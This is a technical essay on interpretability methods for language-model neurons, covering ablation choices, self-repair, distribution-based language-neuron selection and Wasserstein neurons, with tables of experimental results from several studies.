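Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. On a task about names in GPT-2 Small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 33 percent of its loss under mean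 ablation, 18 percent of that under resampling and 11 percent of that under zero ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A single neuron changes the residual stream much less, so spoofing may be a smaller problem when ablating neurons.

Zero is a popular choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale that makes the problem visible. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's values on two matched inputs, and let $\Delta$ be its value on " a" minus its value on " an". Replacing the value on " an" with $v$ then gives a dose of

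$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two tokens, and −1 gives it its value on " a". Take two more invented neurons:

| | Value on " an" | Value on " a" | Dose from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron F | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Neuron G | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation moves neuron F twice as far as switching the article would. If the predictions get worse, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the lost information about the article. Neuron G moves slightly away from its value on " a", so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. An experimenter who saw no drop in prediction quality would wrongly conclude that neuron G doesn't matter.

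If a neuron's mean activation is close to zero, it makes little difference whether ablation sets it to zero or to the mean. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated their top 1 percent of syntax units both ways and compared the drops in accuracy. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with means near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero. A random control is also essential, because mean ablation lowered performance by 5.82 percent on average for randomly chosen units, compared with 7.88 percent for the syntax units.

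For token-selective neurons, the most natural replacement activation comes from the other token. Counterfactual replacement is best when matched sentences exist. Otherwise, one can match quantiles, so that a value that exceeds 90 percent of the neuron's values on " an" becomes the value that exceeds 90 percent of its values on " a". This removes the difference between the two distributions but keeps the contexts in the same order by activation. The average size of the change is exactly the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions, so the intervention tests the quantity that one form of the ranking uses.

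### On-target and off-target damage

On-target damage is how much worse the model gets at the task the experimenter selected the neurons for, and off-target damage is how much worse it gets at everything else. A common measure of both is the increase in negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, an increase of 1.2 means the correct token becomes about 3.3 times less likely on average.

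If $D_{k\to k'}$ is the damage to target $k'$ from changing the neurons selected for target $k$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{Sel} = \frac{\sum_k D_{k\to k}}{\sum_k \overline{D}_{k\to \text{others}}},$$

where the bar denotes an average over the other targets. Random neurons should have a ratio of about 1.

The ratio of on-target to off-target damage can mislead if read alone. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, and replaced their activations with counterfactual values in six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks from other domains, and mean and zero ablation gave similar results. For language neurons, the drops were 20.4 and 0.46 percent, a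 ratio of 44. For formal reasoning neurons, they were 32.0 and 3.0 percent, a ratio of only 11, even though the damage to their own tasks was greater. When off-target damage is close to zero, a tiny change in it can double or halve the ratio, so both drops should be reported with the ratio.

Han and colleagues chose their neurons with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each activation. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether changing neurons chosen by their activation distributions would have an effect.

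### How later layers can hide a neuron's role

Suppose a neuron raises the logit of " an" by 1, and a neuron in a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the earlier neuron removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the missing part as self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.3 - (-1) = 0.7.$$

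*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this kind of compensation between whole layers. Rushing and Nanda found it for individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter, and since the model divides by its length, the remaining contributions grow. This growth restored roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases.

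The compensation may not be a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They then changed those neurons by different doses and measured the contribution of later components. If a later component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead it mostly followed a straight line,

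$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier neuron. A component with a negative $\gamma$ pushes against the earlier neuron even when nothing has been ablated, and ablation only removes what it was pushing against. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The proportion may not be typical, since Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights matched words for truth or falsehood. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, which is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task.

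Layers also often oppose each other on ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors with as many dimensions would have a similarity near zero. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and it was absent early in training, so the models learn it.

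Backup components make the problem worse, because they may do little until another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to produce *Mary*. The gap between the two names' logits was originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changed it by just 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

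Their remedy is to remove the main components first, then look for others whose ablation now does more damage. This ranked the known backup heads above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Doing the same for neurons would take a lot of computation, because each candidate has to be ablated twice, once with the main components present and once without. For Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to more than 900,000 ablations. A practical version would ablate the top neurons of a ranking in growing groups and test for backups only among the next few hundred neurons in the ranking.

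A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component that later layers fully compensate for is irrelevant, or important but protected. For a token-selective neuron, the answer depends on what we want to measure. Ablation correctly measures what the model would lose without the neuron, but it can greatly underestimate what the neuron contributes in the intact model.

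### A direct test with seven languages

The closest test of a ranking by distributions is *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026. It looked for language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, using 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. It recorded gate activations and computed the overlap coefficient for every pair of languages.

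Seven languages can be divided into two groups in 63 ways. For each neuron, the method picks the division that minimizes the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. For example, suppose a neuron's distributions on Chinese and Japanese overlap by 0.8, those on the other five languages overlap by 0.9, and no pair across these two groups overlaps by more than 0.3. If Chinese were separated alone, the largest overlap between the groups would be 0.8, because of Japanese. Separating Chinese and Japanese together reduces it to 0.3, so the method chooses that division and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It accepts the neuron if the largest overlap is below a threshold, set at 0.40 for Llama. This gave 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of two or three.

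To test the neurons for one language, the study replaced their gate activations with their mean values over the other six languages. It measured the damage on separate Wikipedia text and on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences.

#### The older method and what it misses

The main baseline was language activation probability entropy (LAPE), introduced by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. If $r_k$ is how often a neuron's gate activation is positive on language $k$, then

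$$\tilde r_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_{k'} r_{k'}}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde r_k\log\tilde r_k.$$

A low score means that the positive activations are concentrated in a few languages. Tang and colleagues took the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores, kept those that were active often enough on at least one language, and set their activations to zero. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, removing the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale. Removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Removing the French neurons also lowered the score for Spanish, a related language, from 3.51 to 2.29.

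LAPE can miss neurons that respond differently to one language. With seven languages, the highest possible score is 1.95. A neuron that is positive 90 percent of the time on Japanese and 10 percent on each other language scores 1.39, which is clearly lower. But a neuron that is positive 10 percent of the time on English and 90 percent on each other language scores 1.85, almost the same as a neuron that ignores language. A neuron that is always positive also gets the highest score, even if its values are around 5 on Japanese and 1 on the other languages.

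Between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons in the 2026 study, depending on the model, had a negative mean on English, the kind LAPE misses. The lowest figure comes from Qwen3-4B, which the study used as an additional check. LAPE's failure to detect such neurons may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. They suggested that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons dedicated to it.

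One experiment tested the negative English neurons by trying to make Llama switch languages in the middle of a text. It set the neurons for the original language to their mean activation on other languages, and those for the new language to their mean activation on that language. The negative neurons evidently matter more for switching away from English, and the positive ones for switching to it. For switches away from English, changing the negative neurons produced the intended language 75 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the positive neurons and 1 percent for LAPE's. For switches to English, changing the negative neurons worked 71 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the positive neurons and 97 percent for LAPE's.

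#### How much damage the neurons caused

On Wikipedia text, the on-target damage per neuron was 4.9 times as large as LAPE's in Llama, averaged over the seven languages. On FLORES it was 5.4 times as large. The advantage depends heavily on the replacement value, as the increases in NLL on Wikipedia show:

| Target language | Neurons, LAPE / overlap | Zero ablation, LAPE / overlap | Mean of other languages, LAPE / overlap |
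|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 / 188 | 0.004 / 0.011 | 0.004 / 1.466 |
| Spanish | 619 / 616 | 0.066 / 0.165 | 0.075 / 1.843 |
| French | 822 / 780 | 0.121 / 0.297 | 0.141 / 1.208 |
| Vietnamese | 442 / 199 | 0.406 / 0.881 | 0.918 / 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 / 915 | 0.239 / 0.419 | 0.336 / 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 / 247 | 1.724 / 0.834 | 2.169 / 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 / 27 | 0.280 / 0.006 | 0.332 / 0.009 |
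| Average damage | | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 1.20 |

With zero ablation, the total damage is about the same for both methods, and the advantage per neuron falls from 4.9 to about 2.4. The reason is clearest for English, whose neurons average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages. Setting them to zero therefore barely changes their activation on English text, as with neuron G.

The results for Spanish are harder to explain. The Spanish neurons' mean on the other languages is −0.01, so replacing a typical one with zero is nearly identical to replacing it with its mean. Yet the damage is 0.165 with zero and 1.843 with the mean. A few unusual neurons may cause most of the damage, in which case the average damage per neuron is a poor estimate for any particular neuron. Changing the neurons one at a time would show whether they do.

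The overlap method also did better in other comparisons. Changing the single-language neurons that only the overlap method selected raised Llama's on-target NLL by 0.295. Changing those that only LAPE selected raised it by 0.103, although there were nearly twice as many of them and changing them did about five times as much off-target damage. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, changing the overlap method's neurons lowered Llama's accuracy in the target language by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's, and barely affected the other languages.

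In SmolLM3, the ratio of on-target to off-target damage fell from 146 to 69 as the study loosened its cutoff from the top 1.5 percent to the top 5 percent. A ranking in the wrong order would not show this decline, so the decline is better evidence for ranking neurons by distance than the success of the top neurons alone.

#### Which distances found neurons that matter

The study repeated the selection in Llama with other distances. The agreement column gives the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical selections:

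| Distance | Neurons selected | Agreement with overlap | On-target damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap coefficient | 2,972 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 198 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2,999 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 202 |
| Squared Hellinger | 3,066 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 207 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 2,970 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 201 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 5,603 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 81 |
| Energy distance | 4,797 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Wasserstein-1, same number of neurons | 2,972 | – | 0.62 | 117 |
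| Energy distance, same number of neurons | 2,972 | – | 0.77 | 156 |

Overlap, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Kolmogorov-Smirnov selected nearly the same neurons, so the small differences between their ratios are no reason to prefer one. Wasserstein-1 and energy distance did worse, partly because they selected too many neurons. With the same number of neurons, their ratios were still lower and their on-target damage fell even further.

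The study doesn't describe standardising the activations before computing Wasserstein-1 or energy distance, so the result is evidence against only the raw distances. Wasserstein-1 might still do well after dividing by the within-token standard deviation or multiplying by the length of the output vector. Standardising would probably bring its selection closer to the others, but this hasn't been tested.

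Replacing the values of the neurons with the largest raw distances did less damage, which is still surprising because many of their activations must have changed more. How much the gate activation changes evidently isn't a good measure of a neuron's effect, which also depends on its up projection, its output weights and what later layers do with the result.

#### The control with random neurons

The neurons with the most separated distributions also change a lot when their activations are replaced by the mean for the other languages, so the size of the change alone could explain the damage. To test this, the study picked random neurons from outside the selected groups, with the same number in each layer, and shifted each by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart, typically about two. The random neurons caused average on-target damage of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the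 selected neurons. The random neurons' off-target damage was also 0.013, so their effect was not specific to the target language.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but two gaps remain. First, if the selected neurons have larger output vectors, moving their gate activations by the same number of standard deviations changes the residual stream more. A stricter control would match the change in the residual stream. Second, the replacement is close to the neurons' usual values on the other six languages, so they move much less there than on the target language. This difference produces some of the high ratio, and moving the neurons equally far on every language would show how much.

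#### Why the Chinese neurons did so little

Changing the Chinese neurons increased the NLL on Chinese by only 0.009. There were just 27 of them, because the method assigned most neurons associated with Chinese to groups of languages, usually Chinese and Japanese together. The neurons that matter for Chinese were in the Chinese-Japanese group, since changing its 232 neurons increased the NLL by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

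The study attributes the overlap between Chinese and Japanese neurons to the characters the two written languages share. Tang and colleagues had given the same explanation after finding that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same. It is plausible but untested, and one could check it by comparing Japanese text written mostly in shared characters with text written mostly in the Japanese syllabaries.

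### The same test for " a" and " an"

The success with languages makes a similar result for tokens more likely, but the two cases differ in several ways. A language neuron can act at almost every position in a text, so small effects add up over thousands of tokens, whereas an article neuron can act at only one position, and there may be only a few such neurons. The languages also differed in topic, vocabulary and script at once, and the study didn't need to separate these differences. In a comparison of two articles, a difference in context would be a confounder.

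The ablation of a current-token neuron may also have no visible effect for a trivial reason. The embedding of " an" is still in the residual stream, so later neurons can read the article from there. The test has a better chance of finding an effect one position earlier, where the model has to work out which article comes next. In both versions, a convenient measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by another:

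| | " an" as the current token | " an" as the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Position to change | the article | the token before the article |
| New value | the neuron's value in the same sentence with " a" | its mean before " a", after the same preceding word |
| On-target damage | fall in the log-odds of a vowel sound over a consonant sound in the next word | fall in the log-odds of " an" over " a" |
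| Off-target damage | rise in NLL after an equally large change at " the", " another" and other tokens | rise in NLL after an equally large change before those tokens |
| Reverse test | give the neuron its " an" value at " a" | give it its " an" value before " a" |

The change should apply to the gate-up product only at the listed positions, because a change throughout the text would also affect the article indirectly, through attention to earlier tokens. The sentences must come from documents not used in the ranking. For the next-token version, it helps to keep only sentences where the intact model prefers the correct article, since otherwise there is no correct prediction to damage.

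One would then change the top neuron, the top 5, the top 20 and the top 100, and do the same with groups from further down the ranking. If the distance is a good guide, the damage should be smaller for lower-ranked groups. If changing 20 neurons together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, they probably compensate for one another. Repeating the test with the later layers' outputs held at their original values would show how much those layers compensate or contribute.

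The experiment needs two control groups. Changing random neurons from the same layers, by enough to shift the residual stream by the same amount, tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. Changing neurons that separate another pair, such as " this" and " that", tests whether the effect is specific to the articles. Given the Chinese result, the experiment should also include a separate group of neurons that " an" shares with " another" or with words that begin with a vowel, because a search that keeps only neurons unique to " an" might return very few and miss the ones the model uses to choose the article.

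## Finding separating neurons without choosing the tokens first

We can look for neurons that separate two chosen tokens, but this is a slow way to learn what neurons separate in general, because Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 entries contains about 8 billion pairs. Another way is to record every neuron's pre-activations on ordinary text, without sorting them by token, and pick out the neurons whose overall distribution has an unusual shape. We can then look for the tokens that produce that shape.

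### The bell curve as a baseline

The normal distribution is a natural baseline for a neuron's pre-activations, which are projections of the residual stream's high-dimensional vectors onto a line. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that under suitable conditions most such projections are approximately normal. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives quantitative versions of this result for a randomly chosen direction. A trained neuron's direction isn't random. If its pre-activations are far from normal, its weights may point in a direction that separates the inputs into groups, some of which may correspond to tokens.

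*Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that most neurons in Pythia 1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B have reasonably normal distributions, but that every MLP block has a small group of striking exceptions. In Pythia, all the neurons tracked had nearly normal distributions before training, and the exceptions became distinct within 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens. The irregular shapes therefore come from training, whereas two tokens' embeddings differ even in a random network.

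### Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty

To measure how unusual a neuron is, Sawmya and colleagues first shift and rescale its values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compute the Wasserstein-1 distance, the same measure one can use between two tokens, to a standard normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{WD} = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(t) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right|dt,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the rescaled values and $\Phi$ that of the standard normal. Rescaling removes the raw distance's bias towards neurons with a large spread. In Llama-2-7B, one randomly chosen neuron had a WD of 0.050 and one of the exceptions had 0.524. For comparison, a neuron that took only two values, each half the time, would have a WD of about 0.54.

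Neurons with an unusually high WD are called Wasserstein neurons. Sawmya and colleagues count every row of an MLP weight matrix as a neuron, so a gated neuron counts twice, once for its gate weights and once for its up weights.

An odd shape doesn't by itself show that a neuron separates anything of interest, so they also defined mapping difficulty (MD), which measures how far apart a neuron puts similar inputs. For input vectors $x_i$ and the neuron's values $y_i = w\cdot x_i$,

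$$\mathrm{MD} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\;\frac{|y_i-y_j|\,/\,N_y}{\|x_i-x_j\|\,/\,N_x},$$

where $N_x$ is the largest distance between any two inputs and $N_y$ is the median distance between two outputs. Suppose $N_x$ is 20 and $N_y$ is 1.5. An ordinary pair with inputs 15 apart and outputs 1.5 apart has a ratio of 1.3. A pair with inputs only 5 apart but outputs 6 apart has a ratio of 16. Sawmya and colleagues divided by the median output distance because the pairs they cared about, with similar inputs and distant outputs, would have inflated a mean.

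Since the neuron only computes a dot product, $y_i - y_j$ equals $w\cdot(x_i-x_j)$. It can give two similar inputs very different outputs only if the small difference between them lies largely along its weights. We would want this in a neuron that distinguishes two words with nearly the same role, such as " a" and " an".

WD and MD are closely related. When Kong and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by each measure, the two top 1 percent lists shared between 80 and 91 percent of their neurons, depending on the layer. WD is much easier to compute because it needs only the neuron's own values, not pairs of input vectors.

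They also checked whether WD just detects one of two simpler properties. Skewness, the average cube of the rescaled values, measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis, the average fourth power, measures how much of it lies far out in the tails. The WD list shared 39 to 69 percent of its neurons with the list for absolute skewness and 15 to 44 percent with the list for kurtosis. WD clearly measures something else as well, but in many layers over half of the Wasserstein neurons are also among the most skewed. The main ablation experiment gave the same qualitative result when repeated with neurons chosen by MD, but repeating it with the most skewed neurons would test more directly whether lopsidedness is what matters.

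### What pruning showed

Sawmya and colleagues were mainly interested in pruning, which reduces the computation needed to run a model by setting many of its weights to zero. In Llama-3-8B, they removed weights from only 3 percent of the neurons in every MLP layer. This hurt the model's performance more when they chose the neurons with the highest WD than when they chose neurons at random or those with the largest mean, variance or average weight size. When they removed 95 percent or more of the chosen neurons' weights, performance collapsed for Wasserstein neurons but not for random ones.

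Although Wasserstein neurons are sensitive, protecting them from pruning made Llama-2-7B worse at an overall sparsity of 80 percent, because the other neurons had to lose more weights to compensate. Pruning every neuron equally gave a perplexity of 33.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL, so lower is better.) Protecting the 3 percent of neurons with the highest WD raised it to 40.4, and protecting 10 percent raised it to 79.5.

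A second experiment bears more directly on what the unusual shapes mean. Sawmya and colleagues grouped similar input vectors into 16 clusters, made a separately pruned copy of the layer for each cluster, and measured WD within the clusters. In one layer of Pythia 1.4B, 98 percent of the Wasserstein neurons were closer to a bell curve within clusters than overall, with a median fall in WD of 42 percent. This is consistent with the irregular shapes coming from a mix of several kinds of input, each with a fairly ordinary distribution. But pruning alone also brings these neurons' distributions closer to a bell curve, so the clusters may not explain the whole fall. The clusters also needn't correspond to tokens, since they were formed from input vectors.

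### Clamping the negative pre-activations

Kong and colleagues wanted to know what Wasserstein neurons do. They noticed that in models with GELU or SiLU, the irregular part of the distribution lies mostly among the negative pre-activations. Their intervention therefore changes only those:

$$a' = \max(a, 0).$$

The clamp leaves positive pre-activations unchanged. They applied it to the 1 percent of neurons with the highest WD in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. In Llama that is about 143 neurons per layer, or 4,600 in all. The change is small for an ablation, because SiLU's minimum is about −0.28 and clamping therefore moves a neuron's gate activation by at most 0.28.

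One control clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other clamped the neurons with the lowest WD, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did from clamping the Wasserstein neurons. This took the bottom 40 percent of each layer in Llama, 50 percent in Mistral and 20 percent in Qwen.

The grammar tests were BLiMP and Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs. TSE covers subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as *himself*, and words such as *ever* that need a negative or similar context. In both tests the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would get 50 percent. The last row for each model is the average of eight tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge, calculated from the separate scores:

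| Model and test | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons clamped | Perplexity-matched control | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, eight other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, eight other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
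| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, eight other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

On TSE, clamping 1 percent of the neurons brought Llama and Mistral close to guessing, while clamping 40 or 50 times as many low-WD neurons did no harm. On the eight other tests, the matched control did more damage. In Llama, it lowered accuracy on the easier of two sets of science questions from 81.1 to 60.4 percent, while the Wasserstein clamp lowered it to 76.2 percent. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was the only exception for Llama.

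Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because each intervention does more harm than the other on one type of test. That description is fair for Llama and Mistral, but it depends heavily on the TSE results. Llama's BLiMP score fell by 3.7 points, slightly less than the average fall of 3.9 on the tests unrelated to grammar. BLiMP covers many more phenomena than TSE, so the clamp may mainly disrupt a few of them, particularly agreement.

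Qwen does not show the dissociation. The Wasserstein clamp did somewhat more damage than the matched control on the grammar tests, and slightly more on the average of the other tests. TSE, a grammar test, still had the largest drop, at 6.2 points.

The controls don't rule out the possibility that syntax is sensitive to any damage concentrated in a few neurons, rather than to these neurons in particular. The random control changes equally few neurons but barely affects perplexity, and the matched control has the same effect on perplexity but changes far more neurons. A third control could test this possibility by changing a small group of ordinary neurons that strongly affect perplexity.

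The types of tokens affected in Llama support the link to syntax. Compared with the matched control, clamping the Wasserstein neurons made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The articles " a" and " an" are determiners, so they belong to the affected class.

Changes during training provide further evidence. In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues followed the 5 percent of neurons with the highest final WD and clamped them at successive checkpoints. The clamp caused more errors on BLiMP and TSE at checkpoints where the group's average WD was higher. Neither control group showed a clear trend, which suggests that the increase in errors didn't simply reflect the model's general improvement during training.

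#### How much the sign matters

Kong and colleagues also found that zeroing the positive pre-activations of Wasserstein neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, so the positive side still carries most of the information. This fits *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which plotted the two inputs of gated neurons in Gemma 3 4B and found that, in most neurons, large gate-up products rarely occur when the gate is negative. This is expected because negative gate activations are always small.

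Flipping the sign of the negative gate activations did the most damage. For the top 2 percent of neurons, this raised Llama's perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the same values roughly doubled the original perplexity. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign carries essential information. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the sign's importance, because turning −0.2 into 0.2 is twice as large a change as turning it into zero.

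### From an unusual neuron to its tokens

A high WD does not show which tokens a neuron separates. To find out, Kong and colleagues draw 1,000 random pairs of positions from ordinary text and rank them by the ratio used in mapping difficulty. They then look at which tokens appear in the most separated pairs.

For neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B, the ten most separated pairs consist mostly of function words. Their input vectors are all fairly similar, yet the neuron gives them very different pre-activations. In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations are negative.

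Other neurons in the same layer have their own patterns:

| Neuron | What it separates |
|---|---|
| 1168 | the token "and" from a variety of others |
| 4093 | past-tense verb forms |
| 4457 | prepositions and similar words from determiners |
| 4606 | punctuation from other tokens |
| 5776 | numbers from other tokens |
| 6984 | determiners |

Neuron 1168 is the closest example here of a token-selective neuron found without choosing a token first, but it is still a candidate. Kong and colleagues clamped whole groups of neurons, so their results don't show that this neuron by itself matters for "and". Confirming it would require collecting its full activation distributions on "and" and on a list of comparison tokens from new text, then changing that neuron alone.

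Kong and colleagues compared the parts of speech in each neuron's top 50 pairs with their frequencies in the corpus and found that some were clearly overrepresented. The top pairs of neurons with a low WD would be a stricter baseline than the corpus, because the ratio favors pairs whose inputs are close together. If function words tend to have similar vectors, they could be common among the top pairs of any neuron.

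Random pairs are also a poor way to find a particular contrast. If " an" is one token in 400 and " a" is eight times as common, only about one random pair in 10,000 contains both. A sample of 1,000 pairs would usually contain no such pair, so it couldn't reveal even a neuron that separated the articles perfectly. If the list of unusual neurons is short, we can instead compute each neuron's mean pre-activation on every token in the vocabulary. For the top 1 percent of Llama's neurons, these means take up about 2.3 GB.

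One can then measure how much of a neuron's variation a token explains. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used such a score to test several hundred possible descriptions of each neuron, including descriptions of the current token:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2 + \beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of positions that fit the description, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances of the neuron's values at positions that do and don't fit, and $\sigma^2$ is its overall variance. A score near 1 means the description accounts for almost all the variation. If no token or class of tokens scores well, the distribution's unusual shape probably comes from something else, such as topic or position.

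#### Pairs with two negative values

Kong and colleagues also counted how often both members of a strongly separated pair had negative pre-activations. In Pythia 1.4B, both were negative in at least 30 percent of such pairs in every layer but one. This was less common in Llama, where one value was usually positive and the other negative. Llama's early layers had more pairs with two negative values than its later layers did.

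When they clamped one layer of Llama at a time, performance on BLiMP and TSE fell more for layers with more negative pairs. They point out that this correlation could come partly from how the clamp works. Clamping sets both values of a negative pair to zero, which erases the difference between them, while a pair with one positive value keeps part of its difference. They treat the correlation as suggestive, and note that flipping signs, which doesn't erase the difference, was even more harmful.

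### Why the method can miss rare tokens

"And" is one of the most common words in English, and the other neurons in the table separate whole classes of tokens. This is partly a consequence of searching by overall distribution. Suppose a neuron's values follow a standard normal distribution on all text, except that one token, which makes up a share $p$ of the text, has its values shifted up by $d$. Every affected value moves in the same direction, so the overall distribution moves by a Wasserstein-1 distance of exactly

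$$p \times d.$$

For a token with $p = 0.001$ and $d = 10$, the distance is 0.01. The token's values don't overlap with the rest, but the token is too rare to change the overall distribution much. For $p = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, the distance is 0.5, although the two groups of values overlap considerably. No single English token is that common, but a class such as function words can be.

WD uses rescaled values, which changes the comparison. The table gives the distance before rescaling and the WD after it, along with the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero):

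| What is shifted | Share of text | Shift | Distance before rescaling | WD | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 8.2 |
| " an" | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 15.7 |
| A common class | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.1 |
| A common class | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.45 | −0.6 |

Rescaling makes rare tokens easier to detect. A few very large values raise the standard deviation, and dividing by it squeezes the ordinary values towards the centre, which makes the distribution less normal. The fifty-fold gap between the rare token and the weakly separated class shrinks to less than twofold. But the rare token's WD is still only 0.04, below that of the randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B, so a search for Wasserstein neurons would miss it. With the same shift of 10, the common class has a WD of 0.45. The rare token would need a shift of about 60 standard deviations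 to reach that value.

Kurtosis has the opposite bias. In this example, it is above the value for a normal distribution when the tokens make up less than about 21 percent of the text, and it is highest for rare tokens whose activations are strongly shifted. This may be one reason Kong and colleagues found so little agreement between the top neurons by WD and by kurtosis.

Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence that high kurtosis is a sign of token-selective neurons. They compared GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights and looked for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in every model. The 1 to 5 percent of neurons that qualified had very high skewness and kurtosis, with pre-activations that were usually negative and occasionally very positive. The most common type was active almost only when the current token was a particular word or word fragment,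 and appeared mostly in the first two layers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies the same principle to weights, searching for directions whose scores over the vocabulary have the highest kurtosis.

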